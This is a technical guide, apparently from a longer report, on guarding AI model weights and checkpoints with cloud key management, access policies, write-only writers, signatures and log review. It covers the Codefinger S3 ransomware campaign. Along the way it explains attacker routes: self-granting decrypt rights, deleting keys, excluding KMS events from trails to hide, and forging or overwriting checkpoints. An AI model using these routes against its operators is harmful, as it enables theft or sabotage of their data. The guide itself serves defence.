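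The key policy has to allow access from the account where the key users are. AWS's sample policy allows an entire outside account, which lets that account's administrators choose who may use the key, much as the default statement does. Naming only the roles of the training job, evaluation job and inference server is safer. Even then, although keeping the key in a separate account prevents an administrator of the data account from editing the key policy, they may still be able to use the key by running their own code under one of those roles.

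Organisation-wide deny rules address self-granting more directly. Google Cloud's deny policies can block decryption for key managers, or for everyone except the machine identities that need it. The Cloud KMS Admin role doesn't include permission to edit deny policies, so a key administrator can't lift the ban, although whoever manages the organisation's deny policies can.

Two-person approval would suit policy changes well, but AWS doesn't offer it for KMS keys. In April 2026, AWS (2026) extended its Multi-party approval feature to its payment cryptography service, where customers can require two or more people to approve the import of a root certificate even if the requester already has permission. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists protected operations in that service and AWS Backup, but none in KMS.

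A developer on AWS can build something similar by allowing only a deployment program to replace the policy. The program would apply only changes that a second engineer has approved. The developer then has to trust the people who control this program instead. Some external key managers have approval built in. Fortanix, which sells one that works with Google Cloud, says customers can require several administrators to approve key deletions and permission changes.

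Google also rents out HSMs that a quorum of the customer's administrators controls. Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes how they approve an operation:

1. One administrator proposes it. The proposal expires after 24 hours.
2. The required number, for example three out of five, sign a challenge with their own private keys, which they create outside Google Cloud.
3. An administrator runs the approved operation.

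The quorum has to approve disabling, enabling or deleting the HSM instance, and replacing an administrator's signing key. It doesn't have to approve creating or using the keys inside. The list of quorum operations also omits changing who may use a key, so one person with the Cloud KMS Admin role can apparently still give someone permission to decrypt. Google Cloud's advertised claim that the quorum prevents any single person from making unauthorised changes is therefore too broad when applied to checkpoint access.

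*AWS KMS Key Policy Updated via PutKeyPolicy* (2026), a detection rule from the security software company Elastic, flags every successful replacement of a key policy. Such an alarm comes after the change, and an intruder on a fast connection can copy the 2 TB of weights in 27 minutes, so it helps only if someone responds before then.

| Remedy | Effect on self-granting | Who can still get around it |
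|---|---|---|
| Keys in a separate account | Prevents it for administrators of the data account | Administrators of the key account; anyone who can run code as a key user |
| Organisation-wide denial | Prevents it for key administrators | Whoever manages the denials |
| Two-person approval of policy changes | Prevents it for a single administrator | Two people together, or whoever controls the approval system |
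| HSM quorum, as on Google Cloud | None; it protects the HSM instance | One key administrator |
| Scan for people with both roles | Detects it afterwards | An administrator who acts between scans |
| Alarm on policy changes | Detects it afterwards | Anyone who copies the weights before someone responds, or who gets access without changing the policy |

The first two remedies work well together and use standard cloud features. Two-person approval is most useful for the small group at the top of the organisation that those remedies don't cover.

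### Disabling and deleting a key

A key administrator who can't read any checkpoints can still make all of them unreadable by disabling the master key, which is reversible, or deleting it, which is permanent. If the example company uses one master key for the month's training run, deleting it makes all 1,440 checkpoints, or about 20 petabytes, unreadable even though every file remains in place. Using a separate master key for each model limits the loss to that model.

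AWS enforces a waiting period of 7 to 30 days before it deletes a key. The default is 30, according to Cloudaware's *[KMS.3] AWS KMS keys should not be deleted unintentionally*. During this time the key doesn't work, but an authorised person can cancel the deletion. If a training job is using the key, the company will notice quickly because the job's next save will fail within half an hour. A saboteur would be more likely to succeed by choosing an archived model's key and setting the wait to 7 days, since nobody may try to load those files for months.

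Identities outside the list of key administrators may also be able to delete a key. Under the default statement, any identity with full administrator access or full KMS access can schedule a deletion, according to AWS's *Control access to key deletion* (2026).

In April 2026, AWS began recording when each key was last used (AWS, 2026). A key policy can now prevent a recently used key from being disabled or deleted. AWS's example policy blocks both actions if anyone has used the key in the past 365 days. AWS presents this as protection against accidents, but a hostile administrator with permission to edit the policy can remove the rule first.

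The example rule would also stop the company from disabling the key to cut off an intruder during a theft, because a key that protects a running model has always been used recently. A developer can keep that option by applying the rule only to deletion.

A key may still be needed after a long period without use. AWS gives the example of an encrypted disk that stays attached to a server for months. The KMS records no activity in that time, but the server will need the master key when it restarts. In most regions, the usage record also leaves out anything before 23 April 2026. AWS advises customers to disable a key and watch for failures before deleting it.

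Deleting a key can also be a useful way to erase data, which Google Cloud calls crypto-shredding. A developer can erase old training checkpoints after a release by deleting their master key, which also makes backups and forgotten encrypted copies unreadable. The developer first has to move any checkpoint worth keeping to another master key. Deleting the key doesn't affect unencrypted copies on local drives, and it is too late if a thief has already unwrapped a data key and copied the file.

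### Restarts during a KMS outage

A KMS outage blocks restarts, just as disabling the key does. In the example, one of the 100 inference replicas restarts about every 100 minutes, so a six-hour outage would take three or four out of service. If a power failure stopped all 100 at once, none could restart until the KMS recovered.

A KMS outage puts a training run at greater risk. If each checkpoint needs a new data key, the writer misses about 12 saves during the six-hour outage. If the run crashes at the end of the outage, it loses up to six and a half hours of work and can't read its last checkpoint until the KMS is back.

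The developer could have the writer request a few data keys in advance and hold them in memory, or let it save unencrypted copies to a local drive during an outage. Saving unencrypted copies protects the training run, but the KMS can't control those copies, and an attacker who can block the connection to the KMS could force the writer to make them.

### Emergency access

Companies also need a way to recover when an administrator leaves, loses a login or locks everyone out by mistake. On AWS, the root user can restore access as long as the default statement is in place, though AWS advises using it only in emergencies. But someone who steals the root user's credentials can give themselves permission to decrypt, so those credentials need at least as much protection as the key administrators'.

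If a customer using Google's quorum-controlled HSMs loses too many of the administrators' private keys, Google can't restore access. The instance also shuts down automatically unless the customer renews it at least every 730 days with the quorum's approval. Google Cloud recommends using physical tokens for the private keys and keeping at least one spare in a secure place.

The size of the quorum determines how hard it is to misuse emergency access and how likely it is to work when needed. Suppose the example company has five administrators, each with an 80% chance of being reachable at night and a 5% chance that an attacker has taken over their login. If these chances are independent, they work out as follows:

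| Approvals needed | Chance that enough administrators are reachable | Chance that the attacker controls enough logins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.00003% |

The first row resembles the LastPass breach, where the attacker needed to compromise only one of four key holders. Requiring two approvals instead of one cuts the risk by a factor of ten and reduces availability very little. The attacker's chances are probably better than the table shows, because the administrators are likely to use the same login system and similar laptops.

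The company can apply different rules to different emergencies. Disabling a key is reversible and urgent during a theft, so one engineer on call should be able to do it alone. Adding a reader can't be undone once that reader has copied the weights, so it should take two people. On AWS, the company could give the engineers on call permission to disable keys, and reserve policy changes and grants for a rarely used login. One person would hold the login's password and another its hardware token.

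If a faulty policy change locks out the inference servers, waiting an hour for the second person leaves the company short only about one replica in a hundred. A stopped training run is more expensive because thousands of accelerators sit idle during that hour. The company will therefore feel more pressure to allow a shortcut for training, even though the training checkpoints may contain its most valuable weights.

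## Checkpoint writers that cannot read

The checkpoint writer in the example saves the run's full training state 48 times a day, but it needs a saved file only when the run restarts. The developer can therefore make it a write-only writer, a machine identity that can encrypt and save checkpoints but has no right to decrypt them.

Withholding the decrypt right from the training job limits what an intruder can read in the many break-ins that compromise only part of the run. It does not protect the current weights from an intruder who controls every server, because the job holds those weights in memory and the intruder can copy them from there.

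### What the restriction protects

A thief who has only the writer's credentials and uses them from his own computer has no access to the servers' memory. Without a decrypt right, he can't read any weights.

An intruder on a single training server can read some of the model's weights. If the run spreads the model over 64 servers, each holds about 31 GB of the 2 TB. With permission to decrypt, the intruder could download the rest from storage.

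Even an intruder who has copied the whole model from memory would gain from a decrypt right, because it also covers files that the servers don't hold:

- Earlier checkpoints of the same run are worth little to him, since the current weights are usually better.
- Checkpoints of other runs are at risk if they share a master key. A company may use one writer identity for all its training jobs, and another job may be training a better model.
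- Checkpoints that the run saves after he has lost access to the servers are probably the most valuable. A model three days into a 30-day run is far less useful than the finished one. If he steals the credentials on day 3 and nobody revokes them, a decrypt right lets him come back on day 30 for the final weights.

### Resuming after a crash

When the writer is only a few threads inside the training job, the whole job runs under the write-only identity and can't load its own checkpoint after a crash. The developer can solve this with a second identity that reads checkpoints and is active only during a restart:

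1. The program that launches the job creates a grant that lets the reading identity decrypt the last good checkpoint.
2. The training servers start under the reading identity and load the 14 TB into memory.
3. The launcher retires the grant, and the servers discard the reading credentials.
4. The job continues under the write-only identity.

If the run crashes once a day and loading takes ten minutes, the reading identity is active for five hours in a 720-hour month. The launcher needs permission to create grants, so it needs the same restrictions as the scheduler for evaluation jobs.

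An intruder on a training server could crash the job on purpose and steal the read credentials during the restart. The grant should therefore cover only the checkpoint the job is about to load. The credentials then decrypt only data that will be in the servers' memory a few minutes later, though they still give an intruder on one server the whole model instead of only the part that server holds.

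On S3, each file in the checkpoint is labeled with its own address, which makes it awkward to write one grant for all of them. But AWS lets the writer attach an extra label to each upload. If the writer labels every file with the run name and save number, the grant can require that label.

With bucket-level keys, S3 doesn't check a caller's later requests against the key policy, according to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*. The reading identity might therefore keep its access for a while after the launcher retires the grant.

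A run that resumes from an unencrypted local copy doesn't need a reading identity, but the KMS can't protect that copy.

### The multipart problem on Amazon S3

AWS's KMS treats generating a new data key and unwrapping an existing one as separate operations, so a policy can allow the first without the second. A program that uploads a file to S3 in a single request needs only permission to generate a data key.

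Programs usually send large files by multipart upload instead, sending each file in pieces, often several at once, which S3 joins at the end. The program then needs the decrypt right as well, because S3 has to decrypt and read the pieces before it can complete the upload, as AWS's *CreateMultipartUpload* explains. Every piece also has to use the same data key. AWS's *Why can't I upload a large file to Amazon S3* describes how S3 has this key generated when the upload starts, and the KMS has to unwrap it again for the pieces that follow.

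A single request can carry at most 5 GB, according to AWS's *Uploading objects*, while a multipart upload can carry up to 50 TB. The number of files therefore determines whether the example's writer can do without the decrypt right:

| Files per 14 TB checkpoint | Size of each file | Single upload possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 6.8 GB | No |
| 4,096 | 3.4 GB | Yes |

If a connection fails during a single upload, the writer has to resend up to 3.4 GB instead of one small piece. At 10 gigabits per second, that takes about three seconds. The writer can still send many files at once, so it doesn't lose much speed.

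Using smaller files isn't enough, because common upload tools switch to multipart uploads far below 5 GB. AWS's command-line tool switches at 8 MB by default. Another popular tool, s3cmd, switches at 15 MB, according to the University of Tübingen. AWS's *Amazon S3 multipart upload limits* advises customers to consider multipart uploads from 100 MB.

Developers can change these settings. AWS's *File transfer configuration* includes an example for Python programs that raises the threshold to 5 GB. The command-line tool has a similar setting, but on several types of server with AI accelerators, the tool can automatically select a faster transfer program that ignores the threshold. A 3.4 GB file would then probably still be uploaded in pieces, and S3 would reject it. Developers can avoid this by setting the tool to use its older transfer program.

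An engineer whose checkpoints suddenly fail to save will look for the quickest fix, and AWS's help page for this error recommends adding the decrypt permission. The upload then works, but the writer is no longer write-only. Someone who reviews the policy later may not realise the writer was ever restricted.

In a question on AWS's help forum, *IAM role for S3 encrypted upload only*, a user wanted a file server to encrypt files on upload without being able to decrypt them. The user made an easy mistake and gave the server the right to encrypt, but S3 refused a small test file because the server needed the right to generate a data key instead. Granting that right fixed the test upload. However, the user was uploading with AWS's command-line tool, so the same setup would presumably have failed at the first file above 8 MB.

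S3 also requires the decrypt right for any upload that uses a bucket-level key. A writer can switch off bucket-level keys for its own uploads, but S3 then requests a separate data key for every file, or 4,096 per checkpoint and nearly 200,000 a day. Directory buckets, a type of S3 storage with faster response times, always use bucket-level keys. AWS's *Using server-side encryption with Amazon KMS keys (SSE-KMS) in directory buckets* lists both rights as required for uploads, so a write-only writer can't use S3's KMS encryption there.

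Software built on S3 may add its own limits. Cloudera's *IAM Role permissions for working with SSE-KMS* says that roles that both read and write on its data platform need encrypt and decrypt permissions, and that the platform doesn't support encrypt-only permission for them. A developer who separates the writer from the reader also has to check that the checkpointing software supports this.

### When only the storage permission stops the writer

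A developer who can't avoid multipart uploads can give the writer a decrypt right that works only through S3, using the route condition described earlier, and withhold the storage permission to read files. Multipart uploads then work, but S3 blocks the writer from downloading checkpoints, even though the KMS would have unwrapped their data keys.

This reverses the usual roles of the two permissions. For the writer, the storage permission is the chokepoint.

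The arrangement is secure as long as nobody changes the storage permissions, but people change those more casually than key policies. Some upload programs look up a file after saving it to confirm that it arrived, and S3 requires read permission for that lookup. If an engineer fixes the resulting error by granting read permission, the writer can read every checkpoint it has permission to decrypt. An alarm on key policy changes won't go off, because the key policy hasn't changed.

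The lookup is unnecessary, because the writer can send a checksum with the upload and S3 returns an error if the checksum doesn't match the file. The developer can also add an explicit denial to the bucket's policy, which overrides any read permission someone later gives the writer. A label condition can limit the decrypt right to the current run's folder, so a mistake with the storage permission doesn't expose other runs.

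### Encrypting before the upload

With client-side encryption, the KMS permissions a writer needs no longer depend on how it uploads files. S3 receives files that are already encrypted and can store them under its default encryption, which requires no KMS permissions. The writer therefore needs only the KMS permission to generate data keys, even for multipart uploads.

Most key management services can grant the right to encrypt separately from the right to decrypt. Google Cloud's *Permissions and roles* lists one role for each, and an administrator can assign either on a single key. The writer generates its own data key and has the KMS wrap it. In Vault, a key management program from HashiCorp that companies can run themselves, each operation has its own path, such as `transit/encrypt/checkpoints` and `transit/decrypt/checkpoints`. Vault's policies allow or deny access by path, so the writer's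 policy can include only the encrypt path.

Public-key encryption allows the writer to work without the KMS altogether. The developer creates a key pair, gives the public key to the writer, and keeps the private key in the KMS. The writer generates a random data key D, encrypts the checkpoint with it, and wraps D with the public key:

K = E(pub, D)

A reader sends K to the KMS, which checks the reader's decrypt right and unwraps it with the private key:

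D = E⁻¹(priv, K)

The writer can't reverse its own wrapping once it has erased D. A common method, RSA with OAEP padding, can encrypt up to 190 bytes with a 2,048-bit key and the SHA-256 hash function, which is more than enough for a 32-byte data key. Because the writer doesn't contact the KMS, the run could keep saving checkpoints through the six-hour outage in the earlier example without resorting to unencrypted local copies.

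S3 can't do this for the developer because it supports only symmetric KMS keys, where the same secret key encrypts and decrypts. The developer's own software has to do the encryption. AWS's KMS also doesn't accept an encryption context with public-key encryption, so the developer loses the labels that separate one model from another and needs a key pair for each model. A thief could also keep copies of the encrypted files until a quantum computer can break RSA, although by then the model will probably have lost most of its value.

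Storage roles offer a simpler restriction. One Google Cloud Storage role lets a writer create objects but not view, replace or delete them. The storage service handles the encryption, so the writer needs no permission on the key. As with multipart uploads to S3, only the storage permissions prevent the writer from reading.

| Arrangement | What keeps the writer from reading | Does saving depend on the KMS? | Main drawback |
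|---|---|---|---|
| S3 with a KMS key, single uploads | No decrypt right | Yes | Every upload tool has to avoid multipart |
| S3 with a KMS key, multipart uploads | Storage permission | Yes | One wrong storage permission exposes the weights |
| Client-side encryption, data key from the KMS | No decrypt right | Yes | The developer maintains the encryption software |
| Client-side encryption with a public key | No right to use the private key | No | As above, and no labels on AWS |
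| Google Cloud Storage, create-only role | Storage permission | Yes, through the service agent | One wrong storage permission exposes the weights |

Client-side encryption with data keys from the KMS is probably the best choice for most developers on S3. It keeps the labels, and no one has to add the decrypt right because a setting changed in an upload tool. A developer who already relies on S3's own encryption can get the same restriction with less work by using 4,096 files and a test that alerts someone when the writer can decrypt.

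### Codefinger, 2025

A writer that can't read checkpoints can still damage them. An extortion campaign in early 2025 illustrates how attackers can use a storage service's own encryption for this. Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025), a security company's report from 13 January, calls the attacker Codefinger and mentions two victims in the preceding weeks. The attack went as follows:

1. Codefinger found AWS credentials that allowed both reading and writing files in S3. Some were already public.
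2. The attacker generated an encryption key on their own computer and had S3 re-encrypt the victim's files with it. They used SSE-C, the S3 option under which customers send their own key with each request.
3. They set a rule that would delete the files within seven days.
4. They left a ransom note in each affected folder, with a Bitcoin address.

S3 uses such a key to process a request but doesn't keep it. AWS's logs contain only a fingerprint of the key, from which nobody can reconstruct it.

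AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* describes the same pattern from the provider's side. AWS staff noticed many copy operations that overwrote files with versions encrypted under a new key. The attackers had valid credentials and didn't exploit a flaw in S3. AWS says its automatic countermeasures stopped a high percentage of attempts, but that it finds malicious use hard to distinguish from legitimate use.

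The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) noted that victims could restore their files if they had turned on versioning, which keeps the old copy when someone overwrites a file. Halcyon's statement that there was no known way to recover the data without paying was therefore too pessimistic for those customers.

Codefinger's method needs permission to read, because S3 has to decrypt a file before re-encrypting it under another key. If the developer's own KMS key protects the file, the attacker also needs permission to decrypt with that key. Stolen credentials that only allowed writing would therefore not have worked for this attack. The thief could still have replaced the checkpoints with random data and demanded a ransom, but could not have restored them, and the victim might not have known that.

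### Changes to S3's defaults

AWS has since made SSE-C harder to use by accident or in an attack. In November 2025, AWS's *Amazon S3 adds new bucket-level setting to standardize encryption types* (2025) announced a setting that blocks SSE-C for a whole bucket. AWS began applying this setting by default on 6 April 2026, as announced in *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026).

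According to AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*, the change reached 37 regions that month. It covers new buckets everywhere except Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. It also covers existing buckets in accounts that had no files encrypted with SSE-C. If an account had even one such file, AWS left all its existing buckets unchanged, so a developer with an older account should check the setting. Anyone with permission to change a bucket's encryption configuration can switch SSE-C back on, and a checkpoint writer doesn't need that permission.

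Attackers have other ways to lock data. Trend Micro's *Breaking Down S3 Ransomware* describes five variants, some that the company has observed and some it considers possible. SC Media's report on the research lists methods such as scheduling a KMS key for deletion and using keys whose secret material comes from outside AWS.

A writer can also simply choose a different KMS key. The encryption setting in an upload request takes precedence over the bucket's default, so stolen writer credentials might save files under a key in the thief's own account. Blocking SSE-C doesn't prevent this, because the file still uses KMS encryption. The developer can do two things about it:

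- The bucket's policy can require one particular key, as described earlier. AWS's sample policy for requiring KMS encryption isn't strict enough, since it only checks that the request names some KMS key.
- The writer's own access policy can allow it to use only the company's key. A key in another account needs permission on both sides, so the thief can't add the missing half from his own account.

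Neither rule stops a compromised writer from encrypting a new checkpoint with the intruder's key before uploading it. S3 accepts the unreadable file and encrypts it again under the correct key. The company will find out only when a reader tries to load the file. If evaluation jobs test one checkpoint a day, the intruder could lock as many as 48 checkpoints before anyone notices.

### Overwritten checkpoints

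In S3, permission to create files normally includes permission to replace them. Someone who stole write-only credentials could therefore destroy the whole month's checkpoints by uploading 1,440 sets of empty files under the same names, without having to send 20 petabytes.

With versioning on, S3 keeps the old file and stores the upload as a new version. But a program that requests the file by name gets the newest version by default, so a restarting job would load the thief's file. The developer also has to prevent the writer from deleting old versions. Training software often deletes old checkpoints to save space, and a separate clean-up identity should delete them instead.

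A conditional write makes S3 refuse an upload if a file with that name already exists. An intruder can leave the condition out, so the developer has to require it in the bucket's policy. Google's create-only role also prevents overwriting, without an extra rule.

A retention lock protects against identities with broader permissions. S3's version is called Object Lock, and in its strict mode nobody can delete a locked version before a set date, not even the account's root user. Locking every checkpoint of the example run for a week would mean keeping at least 336 of them, or 4.7 petabytes, even if the company no longer wants most of them. Locking one checkpoint a day would take only 98 TB and limit the loss to a day of training. However, a lock on the files doesn't help if an attacker deletes the master key.

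AWS also recommends keeping copies of critical data in a different account. Its main advice for the writer is to use credentials that expire quickly, because it considers stolen long-term credentials the root cause of the SSE-C attacks.

### Forged checkpoints

A forged checkpoint can do more harm than a missing one, because a program will load it. Encryption doesn't expose the forgery, since it proves only that someone with write permission saved the file.

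A thief with only the writer's credentials would find it hard to forge a convincing set of weights, since he can't read the real ones to alter them. But he may not need convincing weights, because some checkpoint formats can run code when a program loads them, as in the Microsoft case described earlier. If an evaluation job opens such a file, the thief's code runs under an identity with a decrypt right and can have the KMS unwrap the data key of any checkpoint that identity may read. Formats that can't contain code, such as Safetensors, close this route. The optimizer's state and the small items in the checkpoint also need a safe format.

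Signatures let readers reject forgeries before loading them. The training job hashes each of the 4,096 files and signs the list of 32-byte hashes, which is about 131 KB. A reader checks the signature and then checks each file against its hash. The list should also include the run name and step number. Otherwise a thief could copy an old signed checkpoint over a newer one, and the signature would still be valid.

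A signature doesn't help if the stolen credentials also allow signing. The developer can reduce this risk by having the training job sign each checkpoint while it is still in memory, then uploading the files under a different identity that has no access to the signing key.

An intruder who controls the training job can alter the weights before the job signs them. No rule on storage or keys will detect this, and evaluation may miss it if the change is subtle. Once the developer discovers the break-in, the safest course is to restart from a checkpoint that predates it. If the retention lock lasts a week and the intruder had access for two, he may have replaced or deleted every checkpoint from before he arrived, so it makes sense to keep an occasional checkpoint, perhaps one a week, locked until the run ends.

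## Logging and reviewing decrypt calls

A thief who has taken over an authorised identity can meet every condition in a key policy, and the KMS will then unwrap data keys for them. The developer is most likely to notice this in the log of decrypt calls. On AWS, the CloudTrail service writes this log, which covers calls to the KMS by people, programs and other AWS services.

### One log entry, field by field

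AWS's *Decrypt* gives sample log entries for successful and failed calls. The invented entry below follows their format but omits the less useful fields. It records one of the example company's 100 replicas downloading a model-a weight file from S3.

```
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/inference-server/replica-042",
    "sessionContext": {"attributes": {"creationDate": "2026-11-03T08:58:10Z"}},
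    "invokedBy": "AWS Internal"
  },
  "eventTime": "2026-11-03T09:01:27Z",
  "eventName": "Decrypt",
  "requestParameters": {
    "encryptionContext": {"aws:s3:arn": "arn:aws:s3:::example-weights/model-a/weights-017"}
  },
  "responseElements": null,
  "additionalEventData": {"keyMaterialId": "1234…"},
  "resources": [{"ARN": "arn:aws:kms:us-east-1:111122223333:key/1234abcd…"}]
}
```

| Field | Meaning in this entry |
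|---|---|
| arn | The caller used the inference server's identity, in a session named after replica 42 |
| creationDate | The session began about three minutes before the call |
| invokedBy | An AWS service called the KMS on the replica's behalf |
| eventTime | The time of the call, in UTC |
| encryptionContext | The data key belongs to weight file 17 of model-a |
| keyMaterialId | The version of the master key's secret material that the KMS used |
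| resources | The master key |

The entry has no error code or message, so the call succeeded. The "invokedBy" field is less specific than a reviewer might like, since in AWS's own sample of a call through a service, it contains only "AWS Internal" and not the name of the service. If the replica had called the KMS directly, as it would with client-side encryption, the entry would normally include the network address it called from.

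The log entry for a decrypt call proves that the KMS released one data key. AWS leaves both the wrapped and the plain key out of the log, so the encryption context is the only field that links the entry to a particular file. A developer who encrypts client-side and gives every checkpoint the same encryption context can't tell from the log which one a caller decrypted. Anyone with access to the log can read the encryption context, and AWS advises against putting sensitive information in it, which would rule out the secret name of an unreleased model.

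The entry contains no file size or destination. The replica may have downloaded all 3.9 GB of the file or lost its connection after the first megabyte, and it may have loaded the weights or sent them elsewhere. Client-side encryption makes the entry even less conclusive, because a program that keeps the data key can reuse it months later without another call.

### How key reuse thins the record

Without bucket-level keys, S3 calls the KMS for every request for a KMS-encrypted file, according to AWS. Rolling out a new model to all 100 replicas therefore produces the 51,200 calls calculated earlier if the loader requests each file whole. Many download tools fetch large files in pieces, with a separate request for each piece. With 8 MB pieces, the same rollout would produce about 25 million calls. To check the count, a developer has to know how its loader downloads files.

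Bucket-level keys greatly reduce the number of log entries, because S3 reuses one key for many files. If calls fall by 99%, the most AWS promises, 512 entries remain. The number could be lower, because S3 generally treats callers with the same role as one requester, and all 100 replicas share a role. An intruder who downloads the model under that role while S3 still holds the key may leave no KMS entry.

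AWS reports a smaller saving for one customer, Simon Data, which cut its monthly KMS spending by over 80% with bucket-level keys. A similar drop in calls would leave about 10,000 log entries for the example rollout.

The remaining entries also identify only the bucket, not the file. Turning on bucket-level keys doesn't affect files already in the bucket, so the log will contain both kinds of entry for a while. A review program that searches for the model-a folder will miss entries that identify only the bucket.

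With client-side encryption, the number of log entries depends on how long programs keep a data key. If a loader caches the key, only its first use creates an entry, and if replicas share a cache, one entry can cover all of them.

| How the company encrypts the weights | KMS entries when 100 replicas start | What the label identifies |
|---|---|---|
| S3, no bucket-level keys, files requested whole | 51,200 | One file |
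| S3, bucket-level keys, 99% fewer calls | 512 | The bucket |
| Client-side, one data key per checkpoint | 100 | Whatever the writer specified |
| Client-side, with a cache that all replicas share | 1 | Whatever the writer specified |

When each checkpoint has one data key and the key isn't cached, each log entry records one replica's request to open the model. This is easier to check than 512 entries for separate files. But with bucket-level keys or a shared cache, the KMS log no longer shows how many times someone opened the model.

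### Storage access logs

For each download, S3's own log can record who requested which file, from which network address, and how many bytes S3 sent. A reviewer who matches these entries to the KMS log by identity and time can see which files an identity read after S3 obtained a bucket-level key.

AWS calls such records data events. AWS's *Logging management events* explains that customers have to turn them on and pay extra for them. Customers can limit the logging to chosen buckets or folders, so the example company could log only the bucket with its weights.

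Reviewers can use the byte counts in the storage log to check how much data each replica downloaded, which the KMS log doesn't show. Each replica should download about 2 TB when it starts, and the whole rollout about 200 TB. If replica 42 has downloaded 4 TB, someone should find out why. The storage log doesn't show what happens to the weights after they reach the replica.

With client-side encryption, the company may need to compare the two logs over long periods. If a thief copies an encrypted checkpoint months before getting its data key, the company can connect the two events only if it still has the old storage log entries.

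### What each cloud records by default

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypt calls logged without any setup | Yes, for 90 days | No | No |
| What the customer has to do | Create a longer record if needed | Turn on Data Access logs | Turn on logging for each key vault |
| What the customer can leave out | KMS calls, from the longer record only | Named identities, or all decrypt calls | All decrypt calls |
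| Delay before entries arrive | About 5 minutes on average, without a guarantee | No figure in the overview of audit logs | At most 10 minutes |

AWS automatically keeps a history of each account's events from the past 90 days in each region, which nobody can alter, according to its *How CloudTrail works*. Customers can't exclude KMS calls from this history. To keep entries for longer, a customer can create a trail, which delivers log files to a storage bucket. Trails include KMS calls by default, but customers can choose to exclude all KMS events or log only write events. AWS classes decryption as a read, so a write-only trail contains key deletions but no decrypt calls.

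Customers have a financial reason to exclude KMS events from their trails, because encryption, decryption and data key requests make up more than 99% of those events. AWS presents the exclusion as a way for customers with several trails to control costs, and advice on AWS re:Post is to drop KMS read events if they aren't required. They are required for a key that protects model weights, because they are the entries that could reveal a theft.

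An intruder could use the same settings to hide. AWS logs the change as a PutEventSelectors operation and suggests looking for one with ExcludeManagementEventSources set to the KMS. This search would miss a trail switched to write events only, as well as the newer "advanced" selectors, which exclude the KMS through a different field. An alarm on every PutEventSelectors call is safer. The trail can't recover entries missed during the exclusion, but the 90-day history will still have them.

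**Google Cloud.** Decryption counts as reading data and goes into the Data Access logs, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging*. These logs are off by default for every service except BigQuery because they can be very large, according to the *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. Changes to who may use a key go into the Admin Activity log, which customers can't disable. With the default settings, a company can therefore see that someone was given permission to decrypt, but not whether they used it.

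When Cloud Storage does the encrypting, the company needs Cloud Storage's Data Access log as well as the KMS log to identify the reader, because the KMS receives its requests from the service agent rather than from the reader. But Google doesn't write audit logs for resources that are open to everyone, so if someone makes a bucket public, later downloads leave no audit entries.

A reviewer with Google's ordinary Logs Viewer role can't see Data Access logs in their default location and might conclude that there were no decrypt calls. Reviewers could also miss calls because customers can exempt named identities from these logs, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*. Google's example is an internal testing account, but an evaluation job's identity should never be exempt.

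Azure's *Audit Key Vault Data Access* says that management operations are logged automatically but that customers must configure the logging of data access. *Cloud forensics* (Dreymann, Azed and P., 2025) draws on the experience of Microsoft's incident response team, which has seen attackers target key vaults. It warns that customers must enable logging for each vault separately, although an organisation-wide policy can do this for them. Without the logs, investigators often can't tell what an attacker accessed.

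Microsoft says log entries are available within ten minutes. They include the caller's identity and IP address, the operation and the full request URL. The listed fields include no equivalent of the encryption context, so an entry may identify the key but not the checkpoint. As on Google Cloud, when the storage service unwraps a key, the logged caller is the service, not the reader.

### How late entries arrive on AWS

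AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delay of about five minutes. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured the delay over a week in the accounts of his company, Tracebit, which sells intrusion detection. Entries took about two and a half minutes on average to reach S3, and 99% arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than 1 in 3,000 took over ten minutes, but the slowest took more than 16 hours, and Cox could not identify why.

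In a region with little activity, nearly every entry took the full five minutes to appear. Cox suspects that CloudTrail collects entries for five minutes and then writes them to a file, and points out that an attacker could gain time by working in a quiet region. Someone stealing a checkpoint from S3 has little choice of region, because the master key must be in the same region as the bucket. But a backup in a rarely used region could give the thief that extra time.

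These are one company's figures, and they cover delivery to S3 but not the other ways to receive CloudTrail entries.

### A review rule for a planned rollout

Suppose the example company plans to install a new version of its model on all 100 replicas between 09:00 and 10:00. Its deployment system can list in advance which identity will decrypt the files, which files it will request and about how many calls it will make, in this case 51,200.

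A review program can compare the log with this plan and flag four kinds of entry.

| Flag | Example of a theft it could reveal | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| No matching job | The inference identity decrypts weights at 03:00, when no replica is starting | The deployment system failed to record a restart |
| Wrong context | The inference identity requests the key to a training checkpoint | An engineer entered the wrong folder |
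| Unusual count | One replica's session unwraps the keys to all 512 files twice | The replica had to start its download again |
| Denial | A backup tool tries to download a weight file | Someone gave the tool the wrong list of folders |

The program needs records of individual restarts as well as planned rollouts, because a thief who downloads the model once produces as many decrypt calls as a single restart. When each replica restarts once a week, a batch of 512 calls arrives about every 100 minutes.

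Counting calls per session also works better than counting them in total. The thief's 512 calls would add only 1% to the rollout's total, and repeated downloads after network errors could easily add as many. But each replica should need each file's key only once, so a second full set of calls under replica 42's session is easy to notice.

For evaluation jobs, the grants described earlier provide the record of matching jobs. Barking Iguana points out that the entries for creating and retiring a grant share an ID, and the decrypt entry between them carries the label of the data. A reviewer can use these entries to check that each grant led to one expected load. If nobody retired a grant, the log shows a creation entry with no retirement entry.

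Denials deserve the quickest attention if the policy is narrow, because programs that work properly seldom request keys they aren't allowed to use. However, when AWS refuses a request from an account other than the key's, it records the denial only in the caller's account. A company that keeps its keys in a separate account, as recommended earlier, must therefore collect logs from the data account too. It still won't see denied requests that a thief makes from their own account.

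On Google Cloud, the log entry for a denied request may omit the caller's email address, unless the caller is a service account. The reviewer would then know that someone had tried to decrypt but not who.

The program must also handle late and out-of-order entries. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* says that log files don't list events in order, so the program has to sort them by time. At the rate Cox measured, up to 17 of the 51,200 entries could arrive more than ten minutes late, so a slightly low count soon after the rollout isn't suspicious.

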